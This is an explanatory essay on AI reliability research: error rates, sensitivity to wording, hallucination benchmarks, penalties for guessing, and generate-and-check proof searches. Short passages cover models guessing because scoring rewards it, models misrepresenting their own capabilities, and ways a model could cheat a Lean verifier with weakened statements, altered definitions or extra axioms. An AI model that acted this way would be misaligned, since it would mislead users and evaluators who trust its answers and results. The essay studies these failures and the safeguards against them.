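Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects in another 23%. These shares are high partly because 316 of the benchmark's 544 prompts include an image, but models also got prompts with images wrong about twice as often as prompts with only text.

Models can usually improve their answers by reasoning for longer. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbols. This is probably because written reasoning relies on what the model has already extracted from the picture. A model that miscounts three mugs as four can reason about the number at length without correcting it, whereas in an arithmetic problem it can redo each step from the figures in the prompt.

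### The same question in other words

A family in Humanity's First Exam varies objects and layouts as well as words, so a model may fail one version because that version is harder. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording. They took questions from four older benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical, and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one in several ways. They discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, then used two automatic checks to discard any that changed the meaning. They tested 13 old models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.1, with random sampling turned off so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

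Faghih and colleagues recorded whether a model answered each question correctly in its original wording, in at least one wording and in every wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the originally worded problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On 15% of the problems, it got some wordings right and others wrong. It therefore solved between 94% and 100% of the problems in at least one wording, and 15 points fewer, between 79% and 85%, in every wording. In some other cases, a model's score was 30 points higher when a correct answer to any wording counted than when only the original wording did.

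Average accuracy hides most of this inconsistency. It usually moved by less than five percentage points when the wording changed, and never by more than 7.3. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings. Yet the two methods led to different grades (right, wrong or not attempted) on 23% of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

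The gap between succeeding on any wording and succeeding on all of them was widest for middling models. The results on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, show the pattern well:

| Model | Right on the original wording | Right on some wordings, wrong on others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 58.9% | 27.1% |
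| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 80.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 7.7% |

Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that solves nearly everything, or nearly nothing, has few questions on which its results could vary. The gap would be largest for models with middling accuracy even if strong models were no more consistent than weak ones at a given level of difficulty. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 1.7B make a fairer comparison because their accuracy is almost the same, and Qwen's results depended on the wording nearly twice as often as GPT-4o's. The sample had only 152 problems, though, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

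Faulty rewrites could also explain part of the gap, particularly for strong models. Human annotators checked about 1,250 rewrites and agreed that the question was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If 3% of rewrites are faulty and each question has five, about one question in seven would have at least one faulty version, which could account for most of GPT-4.1's 15-point gap on GSM8K. However, Faghih and colleagues repeated their validation with a stricter set of judges and report that their conclusions held.

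They interpret success on any wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it consistently. To recover some of that knowledge, they had seven models paraphrase each question before answering. Six got more answers right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but all six also abstained less. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which looks more like increased willingness to guess than better recall. GPT-4.1 is better evidence for the method, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers hardly changed.

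### When a familiar association overrides the prompt

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model might fail on a question even when it has all the information it needs, because an association that was common in the training data can override what the prompt implies. For example, when a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

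In their mathematical account, a prompt contains cues, and each cue suggests a way of handling the request. Here the shortcut $s$ is "short distance, so walk" and the correct path $c$ is "car wash, so take the car". Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ be the frequencies of these pairings in the training data, and let $y_s$ and $y_c$ be the answers they lead to. Under the paper's assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are roughly at least

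$$\frac{P(y_s)}{P(y_c)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c}\cdot\frac{P(y_s\mid s)}{P(y_c\mid c)}$$

The last fraction compares how strongly each path favours its own answer. If both paths are equally strong and the shortcut was 20 times as common in training, the odds will be about 20 to 1 that the model chooses walking.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two cues. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that used the context properly would shift weight towards the car wash. Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in training. If two cues often appeared together, they say, the model may have learned which one matters.

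One test of this idea used 500 questions about daily life, each with two options, one of which was tempting but wrong. In one question, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery and pull its breakaway switch. The user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it, and a model chose walking. The error rate was 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

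At least one of the four models failed on 42% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 53%, so models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. Either similar training data or badly written questions could produce this overlap. GPT wrote the scenarios and Claude helped to filter them, and some are awkward enough that a person might hesitate too. As with Humanity's First Exam, the questions are designed to make models fail, and Hu and colleagues don't present the error rates as estimates of real-world frequency.

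A second test separates missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity might fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models saw only the two names and the description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how long it could reason. The researchers also asked each model two separate questions, called probes, to check whether it knew the decisive fact about each candidate.

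With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases. It answered both probes correctly for 76% of the descriptions but still chose wrongly in 19% of those, which made up 61% of its errors. It had failed both probes in only 1.3% of its errors. Missing knowledge still mattered, because its error rate was 40% when it had failed at least one probe. Across all models and settings, 36% to 80% of errors occurred despite correct answers to both probes. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

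When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, errors disappeared in six of the eight configurations and were at most 3.4% in the other two. So in this test the models mostly had trouble recalling the right fact when they needed it. They rarely ignored a fact given in the prompt, although they seem to do that with the car wash question.

The evidence that frequent associations cause these errors is weaker. Hu and colleagues measured scientists' fame by Wikipedia page views, article length and links, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2% of descriptions in those cases and 13.5% in the others. This is the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred names that were common in training. They conclude that the relevant association must be more specific, such as one between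 a person and a prize. That may be right, but they couldn't check it directly because they couldn't examine the models' training data.

Signs of uncertainty are a poor guide to these errors. Hu and colleagues tested several detection methods on a small Llama model, including one that looks for disagreement between repeated answers. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 50%. The methods based on uncertainty scored 53% to 58%. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 99%, but a user who already had those profiles would have little need to ask the model.

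### Measuring very rare failures

All these tests make failures easier to study by making them common. In ordinary use, a model might fail on an easy question only once in a thousand attempts, and such a low rate is hard to measure.

Benchmarks contain mistakes too. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%, and an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the errors are in the model's answers or the key. For the 2025 paper *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues at MIT went through questions from 15 popular benchmarks and corrected or removed those that were mislabelled or ambiguous. They called the results "platinum benchmarks". Some apparent model errors were errors in the benchmarks, but the best models of the time still failed some of the cleaned-up questions, including school arithmetic.

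Even with a perfect answer key, rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model fails once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. Estimating the rate takes far more. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ attempts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is

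$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

when $p$ is small. To estimate a rate of one in a thousand with a standard error of a tenth of its value, an evaluator needs about 100,000 attempts. For comparison, each model in Humanity's First Exam gave 3,264 answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues consider a standard of "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, which allows ten failures in a million attempts where 99.9% accuracy allows a thousand. Measuring it with the same relative precision would take ten million attempts.

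Kim and colleagues used templates of school arithmetic problems, in which a computer can change the numbers and calculate the correct answer each time. This avoids most label errors and gives a practically unlimited supply of questions. The failures of three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) were concentrated on a few values. In one template, certain values accounted for about 82% of Gemini's failures, including problems that required it to multiply 35 by 43. Kim and colleagues don't know why these values cause trouble, but the pattern is further evidence that errors on easy tasks aren't just random.

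When a model's failures are concentrated in a small share of inputs, an evaluator can estimate its failure rate with fewer attempts by testing those inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose all of a model's failures come from 1% of the possible inputs, and it fails on one in a hundred of those, for an overall failure rate of one in 10,000. An evaluator who draws inputs at random will see a failure about once every 10,000 attempts, while one who draws only from the risky inputs will see a failure about once every hundred and can divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. Kim and colleagues report that their method needed up to 156 times fewer attempts than random testing.

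The saving depends on what share of the failures fall in the risky region. If the other 18% of Gemini's failures in that template were spread evenly over the remaining values, an evaluator would still have to test those values extensively, and concentrating on the risky ones would save less than a factor of six. The evaluator also has to find the risky region. That is feasible for a template, because a computer can generate inputs and calculate the right answers, but most user requests have neither a list of possible inputs nor an automatic answer key.

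## How often models get facts wrong, and why they guess

Published error rates for AI answers to factual questions range from under 1% to more than 75%, even though testers can look up the correct answers. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

### Error rates in everyday use

The lowest error rates come from OpenAI, which tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), summarised by AIGazine, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, got about 0.8% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. A separate AI model with web access graded the responses.

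A low error rate per claim can produce a much higher error rate per response. If a response makes seven separate claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the response has a 5.5% chance of containing an error. Errors accumulate over the steps of a long task in the same way. Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-5.1 Thinking had errors in 1.5% of its claims and major errors in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking.

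OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of newer models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations, then counted the new responses that contained any error and those that repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use because it chose them for their errors, much as Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that models get wrong.

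OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than how often it gets facts about the world wrong. The announcement describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, and 4.2% is about a third of 12.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the figure to 2% on launch day and later restored it. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. OpenAI reports its evaluation scores at whichever level of reasoning effort gives the best result, so a user on the default setting may see more errors.

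Journalists have reported much higher rates. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could use the web. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but many of these problems were not false statements. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

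The 20% is the fairest comparison with OpenAI's 5.8%, but it is still more than three times as high. Possible reasons are that news changes quickly, that the broadcasters tested consumer products from several companies, and that a journalist may call an error major when an AI grader would not. Both sets of graders also had a stake in the results, since OpenAI was assessing its own product and the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for an audience.

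*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and people see those whether or not they meant to consult an AI.

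Multiple models gave misinformation when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact had published its own articles on this material, so a correction on the web did not guarantee a correct answer. Answers can also change from one day to the next, as in the title of the first report from Full Fact's chatbot benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

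### Tests of memory

Closed-book tests don't allow a model to search, so they measure what it can recall. SimpleQA, one of the best known, has 4,326 short questions, many of them obscure, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice-president. Google's SimpleQA Verified is a smaller version with many of the faulty questions corrected or removed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of its questions correctly in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

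Access to search makes a large difference to accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from FACTS, a set of tests that includes one with search and one without. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of questions correctly without search and 73.2% with it. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests ask different questions, so the gains aren't purely due to search. But the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 points to 11, as one would expect if search makes up for a weaker memory.

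A model can fail to score on the FACTS tests by declining to answer as well as by getting facts wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 68.8% across all the tests therefore doesn't show that it gets facts wrong about a third of the time, as Hacks/Hackers concludes. Declining to answer may also partly explain Claude Opus 4.5's low score of 30.6%.

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts abstentions separately. Its closed-book questions cover 41 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main measure, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero, so they were giving nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with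 33, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

The change of version helps explain why one model can have two quite different scores. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57, while Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 a 46. Anthropic published its result in September, before the easy questions were removed. Fable's safeguards also pass some requests to a less capable Claude model, which may have lowered its score a little.

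AA-Omniscience also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{abstained}}$$

A model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, not how likely any particular answer is to be false.

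### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can be right, be wrong or abstain, so no single percentage describes its performance. The table shows all three rates for two older OpenAI models and two leading models of autumn 2026. The results for the older models come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
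|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

The lower two rows follow from Artificial Analysis's published scores and count partial answers as abstentions. Fable got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let $a$ be the share right and $w$ the share wrong. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% give

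$$a-w=0.54,\qquad \frac{w}{1-a}=0.11$$

and solving these gives $a\approx 0.59$ and $w\approx 0.05$.

In both pairs, the model with more right answers also gave far more wrong ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini over GPT-5-mini because it scored 4.6 points higher, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Fable scored about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

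Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Fable then averages $0.68-0.22L$ and Gemini 4 Carbon about $0.59-0.05L$, so Fable is ahead only if the penalty is less than about half a point. Fable is the better choice for a quiz team that loses no points for wrong answers. Gemini is better for a pharmacist checking doses from memory, though a reference book would be better still. In the older pair, o4-mini is ahead only if the penalty is less than about a twelfth of a point.

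These splits can change with the set-up. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5-mini got 22% of SimpleQA right and 26% wrong, both about five points higher than in the *Nature* paper's rerun. In both tests, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and slightly fewer right ones.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models guess partly because the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining unless $p$ is zero. They also prove a theorem that ties hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data.

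For example, a model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right and the rest wrong. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, it will beat a model that says "I don't know" 1,000 times. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that, over time, this favours models that guess.

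Their remedy is an old one from human exams. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the average score from answering is

$$p-L(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$, the examiner sets

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer.

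With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged 0.68 right and 0.22 wrong, would score about 0.02 points per question, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 0.45. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Fable might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The confidence a model should have before answering depends on the situation, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model can't infer the examiner's threshold from the question alone. AA-Omniscience's net score, for instance, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence.

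Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, a broken fix and an admission of failure both score zero. The exception was WildBench, in which an AI model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

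Some scoring has changed since then. AA-Omniscience's headline figure penalises errors, and Anthropic uses the same measure in its system card. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra still gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, two tests of expert knowledge of the kind Kalai and colleagues criticise, and includes a single hallucination figure.

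### Whether different scoring reduces errors

Kalai and colleagues tested their argument on four models with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and kept the first if they agreed or abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results before and after this check when the prompt didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the paper's average scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they could be off by a percentage point.

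| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check improved all four models' scores.

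Some of these errors vary between attempts. When a model's two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and a retry has some chance of producing the right one. About a third of the errors remained after the check for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and two thirds for Claude, which had already abstained on many of the questions it was unsure about. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the model gave twice, so a majority vote would probably keep many of them.

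When the prompt stated the scoring, the check helped in every case. When errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. When errors carried a one-point penalty, the check added between 3 and 12 points to the score. Stating the penalty helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

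However, the models didn't abstain nearly enough when wrong answers carried large penalties. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four averaged below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

When instructed to always make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. Only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so the model had usually been right to abstain.

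The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so the model had been too cautious for a test without penalties. Assuming it stopped abstaining altogether, about a quarter of its new guesses were right. By the formula above, those guesses would be worth making only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a third of a point.

These results are good evidence that models respond to stated penalties, and that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. They are weaker evidence that changing the benchmarks would produce better models, because the experiment changed the prompts and how answers were processed, but not how the models were trained. Benchmark scores also aren't the only pressure on developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, presumably because customers dislike false answers.

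Results since the launch of AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, are encouraging but don't settle whether the penalty reduces errors. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it got about 37% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon later got a similar share right and only about 5% wrong, on a harder set of questions. Developers may have responded to the penalty, but better training methods or commercial pressure could have had the same effect.

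Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer does little to discourage this. If a model answers more questions and gets half of the additional ones right, its net score stays the same, but its users see more false statements.

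Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that any benchmark with a stated penalty for errors also differs from ordinary use. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to follow a test's rules perfectly and still misjudge how much an error matters to a user who hasn't said.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

A model may have a fact stored in some form even when it answers wrongly or abstains. The two-answer experiment gives a rough measure of this. Let $p$ be the chance that a model gets a particular question right on one attempt. Averaged over all questions, the chance of being right on at least one of two attempts is

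$$2\,\overline{p}-\overline{p^2}$$

where $\overline{p}$ is the single-attempt accuracy and $\overline{p^2}$ is the chance that both attempts are right. The accuracy after the check is a reasonable stand-in for $\overline{p^2}$, because a right answer usually survived only if the other attempt agreed with it. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives $2\times 71\%-61\%=81\%$. So the model could produce the right answer at least once in two attempts on about 81% of the questions, and did so both times on about 61%.

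The reliability gap is therefore about 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The same calculation gives about 26 for Grok 4, 14 for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.5. These may be overestimates, since the check could have rejected some pairs of right answers that were worded differently. Lucky guesses also count as successes, but they should be rare on questions about names and dates.

Reversing a question, like repeating it, can bring out a fact that a model failed to give. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name her son. Someone who asked only the second question would have wrongly concluded that the model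 had never learned about the relationship. Newer models have similar trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had learned the decisive facts about Hu and colleagues' pairs of scientists but still chose the wrong scientist.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that repeated attempts would miss. They gave three small open-weight models closed-book questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then tested how well different scores could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. For a given question, their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

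$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

Suppose there is one right answer and four wrong ones. $K$ is 0.5 if the right answer outscores two of the wrong ones, and 1 if it outscores all four.

Gekhman and colleagues calculated this measure with two kinds of score. The external score uses the probabilities the model gives to the words of each answer, which also determine how likely it is to produce that answer. The internal score comes from a classifier, a small program they trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activity. The internal scores were consistently better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an average relative gap of 40%. On some questions, they ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

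This may not count as knowing the answer. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models, and the classifier only had to recognise the right answer. It also learned from labelled answers, so some of its success may come from patterns the model doesn't use when it writes. The results show that the model's internal activity contains information about which answer is right, but not that the model could produce that answer.

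The finding matters for peak performance because pass@k counts only answers that a model produces. A model that fails 1,000 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so some of the missing answers might turn up in several thousand more attempts. The internal scores would have picked out the right answer on these questions, but a procedure that chooses among attempts can't choose an answer the model never produces. Rewording the question, allowing more reasoning or letting the model search may work better than another thousand attempts at the same prompt.

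## How rare successes are found and checked

Extra attempts are worth making only if the model has some chance of success on each one and somebody can recognise a success. When both are true, generate-and-check can find a success even when the success rate is very low. The model produces a candidate answer, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. Whoever runs the procedure reports only the candidates that pass.

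Liam Price, an amateur who dropped out of college, uses a chatbot to work on the open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Price asks the chatbot for a solution, has a fresh instance check it, and repeats these steps by hand until he has something that looks workable.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of attempts a success takes, $E$, satisfies

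$$E = 1+(1-p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E=\frac{1}{p}$$

because the search always takes one attempt and then, with probability $1-p$, has to start again. At a success rate of 1% the average is 100 attempts, though about 5% of searches take more than 300. If an attempt and its check together cost $c$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. Ten-cent attempts that work once in a thousand times therefore cost $100 per success, which is cheap for a theorem.

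### What an imperfect verifier lets through

These sums assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that 1% of candidates are right, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if a verifier accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones,

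$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The table shows some results for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Candidates that are right | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% |

The rarer the successes, the stricter the verifier has to be. A verifier that is good enough for a model that is usually right becomes almost useless for one that is right once in a thousand attempts. Making more attempts doesn't help, because it produces more accepted answers but the same share of them are wrong. Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones doubles the average number of attempts needed, and every answer it accepts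 is right.

If a second verifier also passes 5% of wrong answers, but its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 17% to 80%. But Price's second chatbot is a copy of the first, so it will probably miss some of the same errors. He doesn't consider himself able to verify the solutions, and relies on Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, to find mathematicians who will.

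### The attempts nobody reports

Someone who sees only the accepted answer can't tell whether it took two attempts or two thousand. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained about this in AI mathematics in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote him, "Successes are announced and failures are not," and describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Tao also pointed out that companies often leave out what a result cost, how much human mathematicians steered the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

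He had warned about unpublished failures before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that warning and describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts at Erdős problems. Between 1% and 2% of the attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Even a success rate that low can keep producing headlines. The website erdosproblems.com listed 652 open problems in August 2026, so a model that solved 1% to 2% of them would produce between 7 and 13 new results.

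By October the number of successes was much larger. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta report of 377 results in OpenAI's release that month, most of them from a single prompt. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the number of significant results at 706. Neither figure includes the problems the models failed to solve, and a result from a single prompt may have taken more than one attempt.

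Counts of successes can also include problems that had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333 that he and Price had got from GPT-5.2, believing it to be the first that a model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The following month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its search through 700 conjectures listed as open on the website had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A proof checker cannot catch these cases, because it tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

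### A test that counts every attempt

FrontierMath Erdős provides the total needed to calculate a success rate for one set of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems before the test began. AI systems had already attempted many of the website's problems, so the list leaves out any they had already solved. Bloom picked the problems he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He says another mathematician would have produced a different list. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his, so one new idea might solve several.

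Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, though it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

A model could try to cheat by proving an easier statement that looks similar, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. A program called Comparator blocks all of these. It requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Almost no wrong answers should therefore pass, so accepted proofs would be trustworthy even if the model rarely succeeded.

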